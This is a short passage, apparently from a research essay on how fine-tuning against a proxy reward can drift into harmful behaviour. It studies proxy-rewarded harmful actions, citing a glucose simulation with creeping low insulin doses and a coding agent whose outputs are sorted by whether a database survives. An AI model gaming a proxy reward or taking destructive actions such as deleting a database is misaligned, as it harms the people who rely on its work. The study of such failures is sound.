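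This may make strange behaviour less common, but small updates can add up to a large change, as slightly low insulin doses did in the glucose simulation. The argument also doesn't apply to harmful actions that the original model already takes occasionally and that the proxy rewards.

We could remove the bits that come from spelling by merging outputs that would have the same effects, as we merged outcomes of equal utility earlier. We would still measure about 4 bits for the coding agent, but only if we separate the merged outputs by whether the database survives.
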